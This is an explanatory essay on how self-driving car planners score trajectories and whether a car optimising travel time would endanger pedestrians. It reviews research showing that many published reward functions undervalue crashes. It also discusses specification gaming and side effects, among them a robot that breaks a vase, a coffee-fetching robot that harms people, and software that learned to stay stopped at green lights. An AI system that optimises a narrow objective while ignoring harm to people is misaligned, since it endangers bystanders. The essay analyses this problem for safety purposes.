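# Self-driving cars that optimise travel time, and whether they can recognise the moral implications of harming pedestrians

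## How does a self-driving car decide how to drive?

In a self-driving car, software steers, accelerates and brakes. Several companies now carry passengers in cars with nobody at the wheel. Waymo, which started as a Google project in 2009, had covered more than 200 million driverless miles by August 2026 (Axios, *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*, 2026). Tesla launched unsupervised robotaxi rides in Dallas and Houston in April 2026 (Tesla, *Q1 2026 Update*, 2026).

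A self-driving car decides how to move around pedestrians largely by arithmetic. In the classic design, software called the planner compares many ways of driving the next few seconds, gives each a score, and picks the one with the best score. Engineers call the formula for that score an objective function. A formula that counted only travel time would have no term for pedestrians.

### One car, one crossing

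Suppose a car is travelling at 36 km/h (10 metres a second) on a city street. It is 40 metres from a pedestrian crossing, and a man is standing at the kerb.

A self-driving car first uses sensors to detect what is around it. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes the three kinds on the company's cars. Lidar measures distance with laser light to give the three-dimensional shape of the scene. Cameras pick up the colour of a traffic light or the words on a sign. Radar measures how fast things are moving and works through heavy rain and fog. Tesla's cars use only cameras.

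Software then turns the measurements into a list of objects. The Robot Report describes how this works at Zoox, a robotaxi company owned by Amazon. The software labels the surrounding cars, pedestrians and cyclists and tracks the velocity of each. A neural network takes a condensed picture of the scene and assigns probabilities to each object's possible trajectories, where a trajectory is a path and the speed at each point along it. For the man at the kerb, the output might be a 70% chance that he stays put and a 30% chance that he steps out.

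The planner uses these predictions to choose a trajectory for the car. The last step, control, moves the car's machinery. In Apollo, the open-source driving software of the Chinese company Baidu, the control module uses the planned trajectory and the car's current state to produce steering, throttle and brake commands, according to Apollo's *How to Tune Control Parameters*.

The planner then starts again with new measurements, because the car has moved a little and the man may have taken a step. *The folly of trolleys* (Roff, 2018) emphasises that a car's software makes a long series of choices like this. It makes them with incomplete knowledge, because sensors have limited range, objects block the view, and the scene changes while the computer is still processing it. At the crossing, slowing slightly now leaves more options open half a second later, when the man's intention may be clearer.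 The trolley problem, which philosophers often use to discuss self-driving cars, instead involves a single choice between outcomes known in advance.

### How a planner scores its options

*An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) describes a typical planner that works in four steps. It generates candidate trajectories, sorts them into groups by whether they meet certain conditions, calculates a cost for each trajectory in the best available group, and executes the one with the lowest cost. It repeats the process after one time step.

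In *Waypoints Matter*, Barbera, Artuñedo and Villagra (2026) allowed their planner 4,000 candidates per call, all aimed at points along the next 60 metres of road. When the points were evenly spaced, only about 400 to 711 of the 4,000 candidates were valid on average, depending on the spacing.

The planner in *Safe planning and control under uncertainty for self-driving* (2020) discards any candidate trajectory on which it predicts a collision. It compares the car's planned position at each moment with the predicted position of every obstacle at that moment, and checks whether they overlap. Avoiding overlap is a hard constraint, which means the planner rejects any trajectory that violates it, however good its score.

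The survivors get a score. When low scores are good, engineers call the objective function a cost function. Geisslinger and colleagues name three goals that such a function usually has to balance: mobility, which means reaching the destination as quickly as possible, safety and comfort. A simple version is a weighted sum:

cost = (time weight × travel time) + (comfort weight × discomfort) + (risk weight × risk)

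Each weight is a number that sets how much its term counts relative to the others. Risk is the probability of a collision multiplied by the harm it would do. Geisslinger and colleagues score harm from 0 to 1 with a statistical model fitted to American crash records. The model's main input is each party's sudden change in speed, which depends on the masses involved. If a 1,500 kg car hits a standing man of 75 kg at 10 metres a second, by their formula his speed changes by about 9.5 metres a second and the car's by about 0.5, so nearly all the harm falls on him.

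Two candidates at the crossing show how the sum works. In the first, the car holds its speed. In the second, it brakes gently and reaches the crossing at 6 metres a second. The collision odds and harm values are invented to keep the arithmetic easy, and the odds are far too high for real traffic. The weights are 1 for each second of travel, 0.5 for each unit of braking and 100 for risk.

| | Hold speed | Ease off |
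|---|---|---|
| Time to the crossing | 4.0 s | 5.0 s |
| Braking | 0 | 0.8 m/s² |
| Probability of collision | 5% | 1% |
| Harm if it happens | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Risk | 0.02 | 0.001 |
| Time + comfort + risk cost | 4.0 + 0 + 2.0 | 5.0 + 0.4 + 0.1 |
| Total cost | **6.0** | **5.5** |

At a risk weight of 100, easing off wins narrowly. If an engineer cuts the weight to 50, the totals become 5.0 and 5.45, so the car holds its speed, even though nothing about the street or the man has changed. The switch happens at a weight of about 74.

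A risk weight of 100 is absurdly low, because it counts a guaranteed collision with the worst possible harm as equal to 100 seconds of delay. It gives a sensible result here only because the made-up odds of a collision are so high. If the chance of a collision at full speed were one in a million, and the other odds shrank in proportion, the risk weight would have to be nearly four million before the car slowed down.

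Gerdes and Thornton (2016) point out in *Implementable Ethics for Autonomous Vehicles* that when a weight that large makes one cost orders of magnitude greater than the rest, the calculation can become unstable and produce abrupt or extreme commands. They think it makes more sense to give the car an explicit rule to avoid collisions however sharply it has to steer. In the example, a risk limit of 0.01 would remove the hold-speed trajectory before scoring, and the risk weight would no longer affect the choice.

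A planner with a limit also needs a rule for when every candidate breaks it. Gerdes and Thornton describe a common solution, the soft constraint, which the planner obeys whenever it can and otherwise breaks at a very high penalty. Geisslinger and colleagues treat their "maximum acceptable risk" similarly. If no candidate stays below it, their planner drops time and comfort from the sum and minimises risk alone.

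### A published score, and a misleading one

NAVSIM, a benchmark that researchers use to compare driving software, combines limits and weights in one short formula. It tests a planned trajectory over four seconds of recorded traffic, and a high score is good. *ReactDrive* (2026) gives the standard version:

score = collision × drivable area × (5 × time-to-collision + 5 × progress + 2 × comfort) / 12

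Every component lies between 0 and 1. The first two work as gates because they multiply the rest of the score, so a zero in either makes the whole score zero. According to *FlowR2A* (2026), the collision gate falls to 0 if the car is at fault in a collision with another road user, and to 0.5 if the car hits a static object. According to *iPad* (2025), road users include pedestrians and cyclists, and the time-to-collision component drops to 0 if the car ever comes within one second of a projected collision.

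If the car at the crossing makes full progress but passes the man with less than a second to spare, it scores 7/12, or 0.58. If it slows down and makes 80% of the possible progress, it scores 0.92. If it hits him and is at fault, it scores 0, however far it got. Oddly, a car that stood still for no reason would also score 0.58, because progress and time-to-collision carry equal weight. But the formula measures progress against what a reference planner could safely have achieved, so waiting for someone who is really crossing lowers the car's score only slightly.

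Weights are easy to misread without the rest of the software around them. The Chinese blog post *Lattice Planner规划算法权重* reproduces, from the code, the default settings of a planner in Baidu's Apollo software, which give forward travel a weight of 10 and collision a weight of 5. These numbers can't be compared directly because each weight multiplies a quantity with its own scale, so they don't show that Baidu's engineers cared twice as much about getting ahead as about avoiding collisions. *Apollo Lattice Planner学习记录*, a walk-through of the same code, shows that the planner also runs a separate check for collisions and road limits when it picks the trajectory with the lowest weighted total.

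### Written by hand or learned from data

In all the planners above, engineers wrote the objective by hand. *Baidu Apollo EM Motion Planner* (Fan, Zhu and colleagues, 2018) describes a planner of this kind, which computes a trajectory for each lane in parallel and then compares them. A hand-written objective is appealing because anyone with the code can read it, but somebody has to foresee what belongs in it.

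Reinforcement learning also uses a written objective, but applies it during training. The software learns by trial and error, usually in a simulator, receiving a score for how it acts and gradually shifting towards the behaviour that scores highest. Engineers call this objective a reward function, where higher scores are better. Mathematically, it is a cost function with the sign flipped, so a cost of 6.0 becomes a reward of −6.0.

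A classic planner calculates costs on board for every candidate at every time step, whereas a network trained by reinforcement learning has learned from the reward during training and need not calculate it on the road. The network is also trained to maximise the total reward over a sequence of actions, with later rewards counting somewhat less. Roff gives the example of a tired writer who could nap now but would get more sleep overall by finishing the paper and going to bed early. Similarly, braking at the crossing loses a second now to avoid a possible large penalty later.

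Engineers still have to choose the reward. A 2024 Zoox patent, listed on Justia, ties the reward to the severity of an impact, judged by factors such as speed, angle and area of contact. The patent shows that Zoox wanted to protect the idea, but not that its cars use it.

In imitation learning, engineers train the software to do what human drivers did in recorded situations, so they don't need a formula for good driving. If drivers in the recordings slowed for people at the kerb, the network should learn to slow too, though how reliably it does so has to be tested. Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's self-driving software, gives the example of a car that must either drive through a puddle or briefly enter an empty oncoming lane. In Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving*, Elluswamy calls such choices "mini-trolley problems" and argues that training on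 human data gives the software human values.

### What the operators describe

By 2025 and 2026, the main operators were describing systems that rely mostly on machine learning, but they disagreed about how much else to build around the learned part.

Tesla has gone furthest towards an end-to-end design, in which a single network turns camera images directly into driving commands. According to Fortune (2025), it took the last big step in September 2024, when it replaced its hand-written instructions for motorway driving, having already replaced those for cities. Tesla no longer trains the network by imitation alone. The August 2026 release notes, reproduced in Tessie's *Version 2026.26.6.5* (2026), mention an upgraded reinforcement learning stage. The notes for the next major version, which began to reach customers in November, still contain the phrase "end-to-end driving network", according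 to *Tesla Rolls Out FSD v15 With a 25x Safety Claim* (Faisal, 2026). Axios groups the British company Wayve and the Canadian company Waabi with Tesla in taking this approach.

Waymo also uses large learned models, but adds a separate check. *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (Waymo, 2025) describes a network that predicts what other road users will do and generates trajectories for the car. Waymo trains it partly in simulation by reinforcement learning, which uses rewards and penalties. On the road, a second system checks every trajectory against physical limits and traffic laws, and intervenes if one breaks a limit or risks a collision. Srikanth Thirumalai, who runs Waymo's onboard software, told Axios that purely end-to-end systems could not meet the company's safety bar at its scale. Axios notes that Waymo has a commercial interest in that conclusion, because a high bar favours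 the company with the longest record.

The Next Web (2026) reports that Zoox also has a backstop, a collision checker that runs its own perception software and can reject trajectories planned by the main system. Pony.ai, a Chinese robotaxi operator, has been building its reinforcement learning system since 2020. *Pony.ai at WAIC 2026* (2026) describes a virtual environment in which the software practises difficult encounters with other road users.

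No deployed car is known to minimise travel time alone. Where time is a factor, it is one of several, and is usually called "progress" or "mobility". Waymo, for instance, uses a program called the Critic to flag poor driving, and tunes it to assess safety, compliance with traffic law, smooth progress and comfortable braking. None of these companies' descriptions gives the weights or rewards, so an outsider cannot work out from them how many seconds of delay a given risk to a pedestrian is worth in any of these cars.

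## What would a car that cared only about travel time do to a pedestrian?

A car that cared only about travel time would endanger pedestrians whenever that made the trip shorter, even by a second. It would not try to hit anyone, but it would not accept any delay to avoid hitting them.

### A hundred metres of parked cars

Suppose the car can pass a 100-metre row of parked cars at a steady 30 km/h or 50 km/h. On one pass in 10,000, a figure invented for this example, a pedestrian steps out from between the parked cars, 12 metres ahead. The car takes half a second to react and then brakes at 7 m/s², which is hard braking on a dry road.

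At 30 km/h, the car travels about 4.2 metres before the brakes engage and just under 5 more while braking. It stops after about 9.1 metres, nearly 3 metres short of the pedestrian.

At 50 km/h, or 13.9 metres a second, the car travels 6.9 metres before the brakes start to slow it, which leaves 5.1 metres for braking. Its speed after braking over a distance d is √(v² − 2ad), where v is the starting speed and a is the braking rate. That comes to about 11 metres a second, so the car hits the pedestrian at about 40 km/h.

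The stretch takes 12.0 seconds at 30 km/h and 7.2 seconds at 50 km/h. A time-only objective compares those two numbers and picks 50.

The car picks 50 km/h only because it has no faster option. At 100 km/h the stretch would take 3.6 seconds, and the car would reach the pedestrian before it began to brake. The impact speed of 40 km/h assumes that the car brakes. Unless hitting someone would delay it, a car that cares only about travel time has no reason to brake, and would hit the pedestrian at 50 km/h.

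Now suppose an engineer adds a penalty for collisions, measured in seconds so that it can sit in the same sum as travel time:

cost = travel time + (probability of a collision × penalty)

At 30 km/h the car never hits the pedestrian, so the cost stays at 12.0. This figure leaves out the occasional emergency stop, which adds about a thousandth of a second to the average. At 50 km/h the cost is 7.2 plus one ten-thousandth of the penalty.

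| Penalty for a collision | Cost at 30 km/h | Cost at 50 km/h | Car picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.0 | 7.2 | 50 |
| 1 hour | 12.0 | 7.6 | 50 |
| 10 hours | 12.0 | 10.8 | 50 |
| 13 hours 20 minutes | 12.0 | 12.0 | Tie |
| 24 hours | 12.0 | 15.8 | 30 |

Driving at 50 saves 4.8 seconds per pass, so the penalty has to exceed 4.8 × 10,000 = 48,000 seconds, or about 13 hours, before the car slows down. Over 10,000 passes at the higher speed, the car saves that much time and hits one person on average.

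With these two speeds, the car behaves the same with a ten-hour penalty as with no penalty, even though the drive takes only 12 seconds. A rarer danger would need an even larger penalty to change the car's behaviour, as with the risk weight at the crossing. How large the penalty should be, and whether harm to a person should be weighed against travel time at all, are separate questions.

### Indifferent, not hostile

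In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), Amodei, Olah and colleagues illustrate the general problem with the example of a robot that has to move a box across a room. If the robot is rewarded only for moving the box, it will probably knock over a vase in its path. They write that an objective covering only one aspect of the world may "implicitly express indifference" over the others, so the robot might cause major disruption for even a tiny advantage in its task.

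In the parked-cars example, leaving pedestrians out of the objective is mathematically the same as including them with a penalty of zero. The planner works from that formula, however much the engineer may care about pedestrians.

A hostile car, whose objective rewarded collisions, would slow down or take a detour to hit someone. The time-only car wouldn't delay its trip to hit a pedestrian or to avoid one. It might look safe on an empty road, because it differs from a safe car only when driving safely takes extra time, so a test drive with nobody about would reveal little.

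The time-only car would still avoid some collisions, because a wrecked car arrives late. Russell, in *Provably Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, makes a similar point about a robot that fetches coffee. Such a robot has no fear of death, but it would avoid being destroyed because it is hard to fetch the coffee if you are dead. (Stuart Russell is a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of a standard AI textbook.)

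This kind of caution would make the car go much further out of its way to avoid a parked lorry than a child, even though the child needs the protection more. Suppose the 1,500 kg car from the previous section is travelling at 40 km/h. By the collision formula that Geisslinger and colleagues use, hitting a 25 kg child would change the car's speed by about 0.2 metres a second, and hitting a parked 15-tonne lorry would change it by about 10 metres a second. Hitting the child might therefore barely interrupt the trip, whereas hitting the lorry would end it.

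An objective that counted repair bills would have the same bias. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) points out that penalties for repair costs and collisions overlap because both discourage damage to the car, but only the collision penalty can also cover harm to people.

Hitting a pedestrian might also delay the car, because it would have to wait for the police. But a two-hour wait on one pass in 10,000 adds only 0.72 seconds to the average trip, so the average trip is still much shorter at 50 km/h. If driving on would save those two hours, a time-only objective would favour it.

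### As fast as possible to the airport

The Future of Life Institute's *Benefits & Risks of Artificial Intelligence* gives a well-known example of the same failure. A passenger tells an obedient car to reach the airport as fast as possible. The car follows the order literally, and the passenger arrives "chased by helicopters and covered in vomit". The example is often linked with the physicist Max Tegmark, the institute's president.

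A request for the fastest possible trip leaves out the law and the passenger's comfort. A passenger who gets sick on the way will word the next request more carefully. A pedestrian didn't make the request and may be killed, so market pressure is less likely to correct an objective that ignores pedestrians than one that makes customers sick.

Russell traces this worry to the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who warned in 1960, long before self-driving cars, that we had better be sure "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". Russell also cites King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for, and imagines a household robot that cooks the cat for dinner because it doesn't realise that the cat's sentimental value outweighs its nutritional value. *Be Considerate* (2021) recounts another example from Russell's 2019 book, in which a robot sent out for coffee kills everyone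 in the coffee shop who stands in its way.

Russell (2014), in *Of myths and moonshine*, argued that a system whose objective depends on only some of the variables it controls will often push the others to extreme values. If people care about one of those, the result may be terrible. In the parked-cars example, the neglected variable is the speed at which the car would strike someone. It goes to an extreme because it rises with driving speed, and driving faster shortens the trip. A neglected variable with no connection to travel time could end up anywhere, so this happens often but not always.

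The example also illustrates Goodhart's law, which Knox and colleagues cite: when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. When careful people drive, travel time is a decent measure of how well a trip went, because a shorter trip usually means a better route or less traffic. But software that minimises travel time also evaluates trips that no careful driver would make, and many of those are short because the car doesn't slow down for anyone.

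Engineers don't have to remove travel time from the objective, since passengers do want to arrive. Knox and colleagues distinguish between outcomes that people want, such as progress and the absence of collisions, and habits that usually go with good driving, such as staying in lane. Rewarding a habit can backfire, because a penalty for changing lanes also discourages the car from moving away from a pedestrian who is acting unpredictably. Trading one desired outcome against another is fine if the weights are right. In their example, a correctly weighted fuel saving should have almost no effect on collisions, because avoiding a crash matters so much more. The same should hold for time, though most of the published reward functions they tested gave collisions too little weight.

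### Could one penalty cover everything left out?

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021) describes how designers can leave out something that seems irrelevant and later turns out to matter. A car's designers might overlook that it frightens cyclists by passing too close, or that it holds up an ambulance while waiting to turn. This kind of mistake is more likely than forgetting pedestrians altogether, which no competent engineer would do.

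Amodei and colleagues doubt that designers can list every such thing. Designers can penalise the robot for breaking the vase, but it might also short out a socket or damage the walls. Amodei and colleagues suggest, among other things, penalising change to the environment in general, so that the robot does its job in ways that disturb little else. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), which presents small simulated worlds for testing AI software, also looks for a general heuristic against side effects.

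The difficulty is deciding what to compare the change with. A natural baseline is what would have happened if the machine had done nothing, but Amodei and colleagues point out that doing nothing may be far from passive for a robot carrying a heavy box. The problem is worse for a car in traffic, where doing nothing could mean rolling on with nobody steering or stopping abruptly in a live lane.

A penalty on change is also only a stand-in for concern about people. Amodei and colleagues note that there is no reason to avoid a side effect everyone likes. For dangers engineers already know about, it seems much simpler to penalise harm to people directly and keep the general penalty for dangers they did not foresee.

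Another approach is to make the software uncertain about its objective. Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, argues that machines should treat human preferences as not fully known and keep learning about them. Such a machine would tend to leave things alone when it is uncertain of their value.

In the parked-cars example, suppose the software assigns a 90% probability that hitting a person carries no penalty and a 10% probability that it carries a penalty of a million seconds. The average penalty is 100,000 seconds, which is above the break-even point, so the car drives at 30 km/h. Even a small probability that people matter is enough to slow the car, but someone has to include that possibility in the software. If every possible objective in the software ignores pedestrians, the average penalty is still zero.

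### Would a cleverer car be more careful?

If engineers improved everything about the car except its time-only objective, it could react instantly and brake from 50 km/h to about 18 km/h before reaching the pedestrian. But it would still have no reason to brake unless a collision would delay it. Even then, it could use its better reactions to drive faster at the same risk of delay. Predicting the pedestrian's injuries perfectly would make no difference to its choice.

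The same improvements would help pedestrians if the objective included a large enough collision penalty, because the car could use its better reactions to find a speed that was both quick and safe. Greater ability makes a car better at achieving whatever its objective counts. Russell makes this point about AI as a whole, where systems have become better at making decisions without necessarily making better ones. Roff writes of self-driving cars that "unless one already knows the right answer, the math cannot help."

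Russell rejects the argument that more intelligent machines will have more altruistic goals because more intelligent humans tend to have them. He says there is very little evidence for the claim about humans, and that it wouldn't support the conclusion about machines anyway. That seems right. If more intelligent people are kinder, the reason may lie in how humans grow up and in their capacity for sympathy, both of which a trajectory planner lacks.

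A better objection starts from how engineers now build capable software. A network that learns from human drivers gets its skill and its caution from the same recordings. To imitate people well on a street full of parked cars, it has to learn to slow down as they do, so imitating them better also makes it drive more carefully. Similarly, software that interprets language well would take "as fast as possible" to exclude running people over.

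This objection shows that a network can acquire ability and concern for people together, but the concern comes from the human examples and from training the network to match them. If engineers trained the same network further with a reward for short trips alone, that training would tend to reduce its caution wherever caution made trips longer. Software can also understand what a passenger meant without having an objective that makes it act on that understanding.

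### What "explicitly restricted" means

The claim that a car built to save time will endanger people unless someone explicitly restricts it has two possible meanings. It could mean that someone must write a rule, limit or penalty about hitting people, or that concern for people must enter the software somehow, whether through a written rule or through learning.

The argument shows that a car gives no weight to harm that its objective leaves out, and that making the car more intelligent doesn't change this. It doesn't show that an engineer has to program that weight in by hand.

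Software could in principle infer how much people value avoiding a collision from the way they drive. Russell describes inverse reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm observes behaviour and infers the reward function behind it. A driver who passes the parked cars at 30 km/h gives up 4.8 seconds to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of hitting someone. If the driver knows those odds, the algorithm can infer that avoiding the collision is worth more than 48,000 seconds to them.

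Russell's *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* gives another reason to want more than written rules, which is that people can't necessarily articulate their values, so machines have to be able to respond to values nobody has spelled out. Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Will Do What We Ask. That's a Problem* (2020) gives a mild example from the roboticist Dorsa Sadigh, who has often got stuck behind stalled self-driving cars in San Francisco. The cars were following an instruction to avoid moving objects, such as a plastic bag blowing in the wind.

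Learning from drivers' behaviour can also go wrong, because people don't always act on their values. In Russell's example, one player usually loses a game of chess, but not on purpose. Similarly, a driver who passes the parked cars at 50 km/h probably isn't thinking about pedestrians at all, let alone deciding that 13 hours of saved time is worth hitting one. Software that assumed the driver's speed reflected the driver's values would learn a penalty below 48,000 seconds and also drive at 50 km/h.

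Even when a car learns from examples to avoid harming pedestrians, people have to choose the examples and check what it learned. Roff thinks it is absurd to say that the car has a moral obligation not to kill anyone, but not at all absurd to question the engineers who chose its objectives.

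## Have real driving objectives undervalued harm to people?

Many driving objectives in published research have undervalued harm to people. In 2021, Knox and colleagues found that most of the reward functions they could score gave a car more points for driving halfway to its destination and crashing than for staying parked. Several published since then do the same. Outsiders can't run this test on commercial cars because the companies haven't published the weights in their objectives.

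### Crash halfway or stay parked?

Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 papers on reinforcement learning for self-driving cars and studied 10 of them closely, writing to the researchers for details that the papers left out. They then compared two trips that almost everyone would rank the same way. In one, the car drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. In the other, it never leaves its parking space.

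Nine of the ten reward functions allowed the comparison. In the tenth, the simulated task seemed to make collisions impossible. Seven of the nine scored the crash higher. One of those seven came from a racing video game, and Knox's team thinks real-world safety standards shouldn't apply to it. Without it, the count is six of eight.

One example is CIRL, a 2018 system in which the car earned points equal to its speed in kilometres per hour every tenth of a second. It lost 100 points for hitting a vehicle or a pedestrian, which it could earn back in under a fifth of a second at 60 km/h. Knox and colleagues calculated that a one-kilometre trip with a crash halfway would score 16,900, against 0 for staying parked. They assumed that the crashing car also spent a second in the oncoming lane and lost 1,000 points for it, ten times the penalty for hitting a pedestrian.

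CIRL's reward function still gave its highest score, 36,000, to a safe arrival. A crash ended the trip, so the car lost the points it would have earned on the rest of it. This discouraged collisions, but mostly through lost progress, so the deterrent shrank as the car neared its destination.

### How many crashes are too many?

The other two reward functions scored parking above crashing. To find out how much crashing they would tolerate, Knox and colleagues calculated an indifference point. Suppose a car arrives safely on a fraction p of its trips and crashes halfway on the rest. The indifference point is the value of p at which driving and staying parked have the same average score:

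parked score = p × arrival score + (1 − p) × crash score

Driving scores better than parking only if the car succeeds more often than that. People make a similar judgement when they decide not to drive in a snowstorm.

In 2018, David Isele and colleagues wrote one of these two functions for a car crossing a junction. The car loses 0.01 points every 0.2 seconds and 10 points for a collision, and gains 1 point for getting across. Knox's team assumed that a crossing takes 4 seconds and that the car has 20 seconds to complete it.

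| Outcome | Points for time | Other points | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gets across in 4 s | −0.2 | +1 | 0.8 |
| Crashes after 2 s | −0.1 | −10 | −10.1 |
| Stays put for 20 s | −1.0 | 0 | −1.0 |

With these scores, the formula gives p = 9.1 / 10.9, or about 0.835. So a car that got across 84 times in 100 and crashed the other 16 would score slightly better than one that never set off.

The same figure gives a distance between crashes:

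distance per crash = (p / (1 − p) + 0.5) × length of one trip

At the indifference point, the car completes an average of about five crossings before crashing halfway through the next. Each crossing is about 20 metres long, so the car crashes roughly once every 110 metres.

The strictest of the nine functions, from a 2019 system called LeTS-Drive, would allow a crash about every kilometre. Knox and colleagues estimated crash rates for several groups of American drivers, including drunk 16- and 17-year-olds. None of the nine functions required a car to drive more safely than the drunk teenagers, and LeTS-Drive's allowed about 2,000 times their crash rate. Those figures imply that the teenagers crash about once every 2,000 km. To require that level of safety, the junction function would need a collision penalty of about 180,000 points instead of 10.

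These are rough estimates. Knox's team had to guess the trip length for several papers, and its figures for human drivers count only crashes reported to the police, which leaves out small bumps that a simulator would record. Better data could change the factor of 2,000 a lot, but probably not enough to close the gap.

### Why are the penalties so small?

Researchers have a practical reason for keeping the penalty low. Early in training, the software crashes constantly. If the penalty for each crash is very large, it may learn to stand still and never get the practice it needs. Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025) give this reason in *CaRL* for subtracting only 1 point for a collision when a complete route is worth 100.

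Knox and colleagues reply that there are other ways to get a learner moving. Researchers can start with software that already drives reasonably well, or they can start with a small penalty and raise it as the driving improves, until it reaches the value people would want on a real road. A fixed penalty low enough to keep a beginner moving will be too low for a car that has learned to drive.

A temporary penalty like this is reward shaping, which means adding rewards as hints to help the software learn. Knox's team accepts shaping if researchers keep the hints separate from the real goal and can show that the hints don't change which way of driving is best. At least 13 of the 19 papers used shaping. None of the eight papers that the team studied closely specified which rewards were hints and which were the goal.

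Hints in a reward function can also make a car too cautious. Jaeger and colleagues retrained an older driving system called Roach, whose reward function gave points for matching a target speed. At a red light the target was zero, so a stationary car earned full points at no risk. Some versions of the software learned to stay stopped at a green light until it turned red again.

The weights mostly came from trial and error. Eight research teams told Knox and colleagues how they had designed their reward functions, and all eight had adjusted the function until the software drove acceptably. A penalty of 10 that comes out of this process is the number that got one learning algorithm to drive in one simulator, and it may reflect very little about how bad anyone thinks a collision is. Knox's team also suspects that researchers train the final version for longer than the trial versions, which would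 give the software time to learn bad behaviour that never appeared during tuning.

### Have later reward functions done better?

Three later papers give enough detail to repeat the parked-car test, at least roughly. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *A Safety-Oriented Self-Learning Algorithm for Autonomous Driving*, trained a car in simulated traffic where pedestrians crossed at random. Jaeger and colleagues trained theirs in two simulators, CARLA and nuPlan, with a slightly different reward function in each. Selim, Cipriani and Johansson (2026), in *Beyond Policy Support*, trained their software on recorded drives, then tried it on a real truck. Two of these three researchers work for the truck maker TRATON.

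| Reward function | Penalty for a crash | Crash halfway | Stay parked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | 5 | about 200 | 0 |
| Jaeger and colleagues, CARLA | 1 | 49 | 0 |
| Jaeger and colleagues, nuPlan | 0.4 | 49.6 | 60 |
| Selim and colleagues | 5 | about 24 | about 0 |

Two rows depend on assumptions. Yang and colleagues don't give their unit of distance or the length of a run, so the estimate is based on the 415 points their software earned on average. The figure for Selim and colleagues assumes that a truck driving at the speed limit earns one point every tenth of a second. It covers a trip of only two 3.2-second stretches, the second of which ends in a crash, and a longer trip would make the crash look even better.

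Three of the four reward functions fail. In CARLA, where the training routes are a kilometre long, a car scores higher than a parked one if it drives more than 10 metres before it hits something. The reward function in *Salience-Invariant Consistent Policy Learning*, a 2025 paper that uses CARLA mainly to test image-based learning, has the same fault in a simpler form. It subtracts 100 points for a collision and also 100 for standing still after the first ten seconds, so a car that makes a little progress before crashing scores higher than one that stays parked.

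The nuPlan version passes because it gives the car points for each moment of a 15-second simulation that it gets through without a crash. Jaeger and colleagues added this bonus after seeing cars drive aggressively for short-term progress and do less to avoid collisions. But it passes only weakly. A safe arrival scores 100, so the indifference point is 10.4 / 50.4, or about 0.21. This means a car that crashed on nearly four trips out of five would score as well as one that never moved.

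In this small sample, the penalty for a crash hasn't improved much since 2021, but the documentation has. Of the ten papers that Knox and colleagues studied closely, only one fully described its reward function, the conditions that end a trip, the length of a time step and the discount on later rewards. Selim and colleagues give all four.

Many reward functions also give every collision the same penalty. Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024) point out in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* that this makes a gentle bump as bad as hitting a pedestrian at high speed. They recommend penalties that depend on how severe the collision is and whom the car hits. *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) does set a higher penalty for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist (15 points) than for hitting another vehicle (10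 points). Leaving the road also carries a 15-point penalty, and the reward for reaching the destination is 25 points.

Another fault, which is easier to fix, is that an objective can penalise waiting as heavily as crashing. A 2019 reward function that Knox and colleagues assessed subtracted 0.1 points every tenth of a second and 10 points for a collision, so a car stuck behind an obstacle would lose as much by waiting ten seconds as by driving into it. *Balancing Progress and Safety* (2025) avoids penalising a car that runs out of time, and adds a penalty for getting dangerously close to other vehicles and fixed obstacles.

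### Does a bad reward function make a dangerous car?

Real driving objectives have not necessarily undervalued harm to people. In CARLA, the software that Jaeger and colleagues trained scored 0.01 on the benchmark's measure of pedestrian collisions, where lower is better, while Roach scored 0.45. The new software's reward function fails the parked-car test, but the software probably learned to avoid pedestrians because a crash also ends the trip and forfeits the rest of the route. The parked-car test is about whether a car should set off at all. Once the car is moving, it can usually earn more reward by avoiding the crash and finishing the route.

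The same function also gives no points for arriving sooner. A slow, safe trip and a fast, safe trip both earn 100, although the usual discount on later rewards creates some urgency during training. So a reward function can penalise crashes far too little and still do little to encourage speed. The worrying combination is a small crash penalty and a large reward for speed. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) includes rewards for fast completion among the terms researchers use.

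Yang and colleagues reward speed, and their results suggest that a car crashes more often when nothing else restrains it. Software that learned to control the car directly by reinforcement learning averaged 12.9 metres a second and crashed in 3 of 30 runs. Their full system, which started from human demonstrations and passed its decisions through a separate program with hard constraints on hitting obstacles, averaged 9.3 metres a second and didn't crash. Thirty runs are too few to show that the full system is safe, since a car that crashed on average once in 20 runs would still complete 30 without a crash about a fifth of the time. But the difference in speed is large, and the researchers say that the faster software sacrificed safety for speed.

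Selim and colleagues restrain their software differently, by penalising it during training for straying too far from what drivers did in the recordings. In both projects, much of the caution comes from outside the reward function. That can work well, but the reward function then no longer fully describes what the car is meant to do, and anyone who reuses it without the other parts will get a more reckless car.

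Some researchers deliberately give some simulated drivers a low penalty for crashing. Sisask et al. (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, train simulated drivers in traffic with one another and give each a random collision penalty weight between 0 and 1, so that the traffic contains many kinds of driver. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) also varies the weights during training, then fixes them for deployment. A low penalty in this kind of training is not evidence of how much weight the finished car gives to a collision.

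### Pace and caution in commercial cars

Companies have also had to choose between speed and caution. In early 2022 Tesla recalled nearly 54,000 cars in the United States because a test version of its driving software could let cars roll through all-way stop junctions at up to 5.6 mph (9 km/h) without stopping. The software did this only if it detected no moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists nearby, and Tesla said it knew of no resulting crashes or injuries. The company switched the feature off after talks with the federal road safety regulator.

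In October 2025 Tesla introduced a mode called Mad Max, which drives faster and changes lanes more often than the existing Hurry mode. The company shared a post that recommended it to people running late. A human driver still has to supervise the car. Waymo also made its driverless cars more assertive that year, for example when changing lanes, and argued that overly passive cars disrupt traffic.

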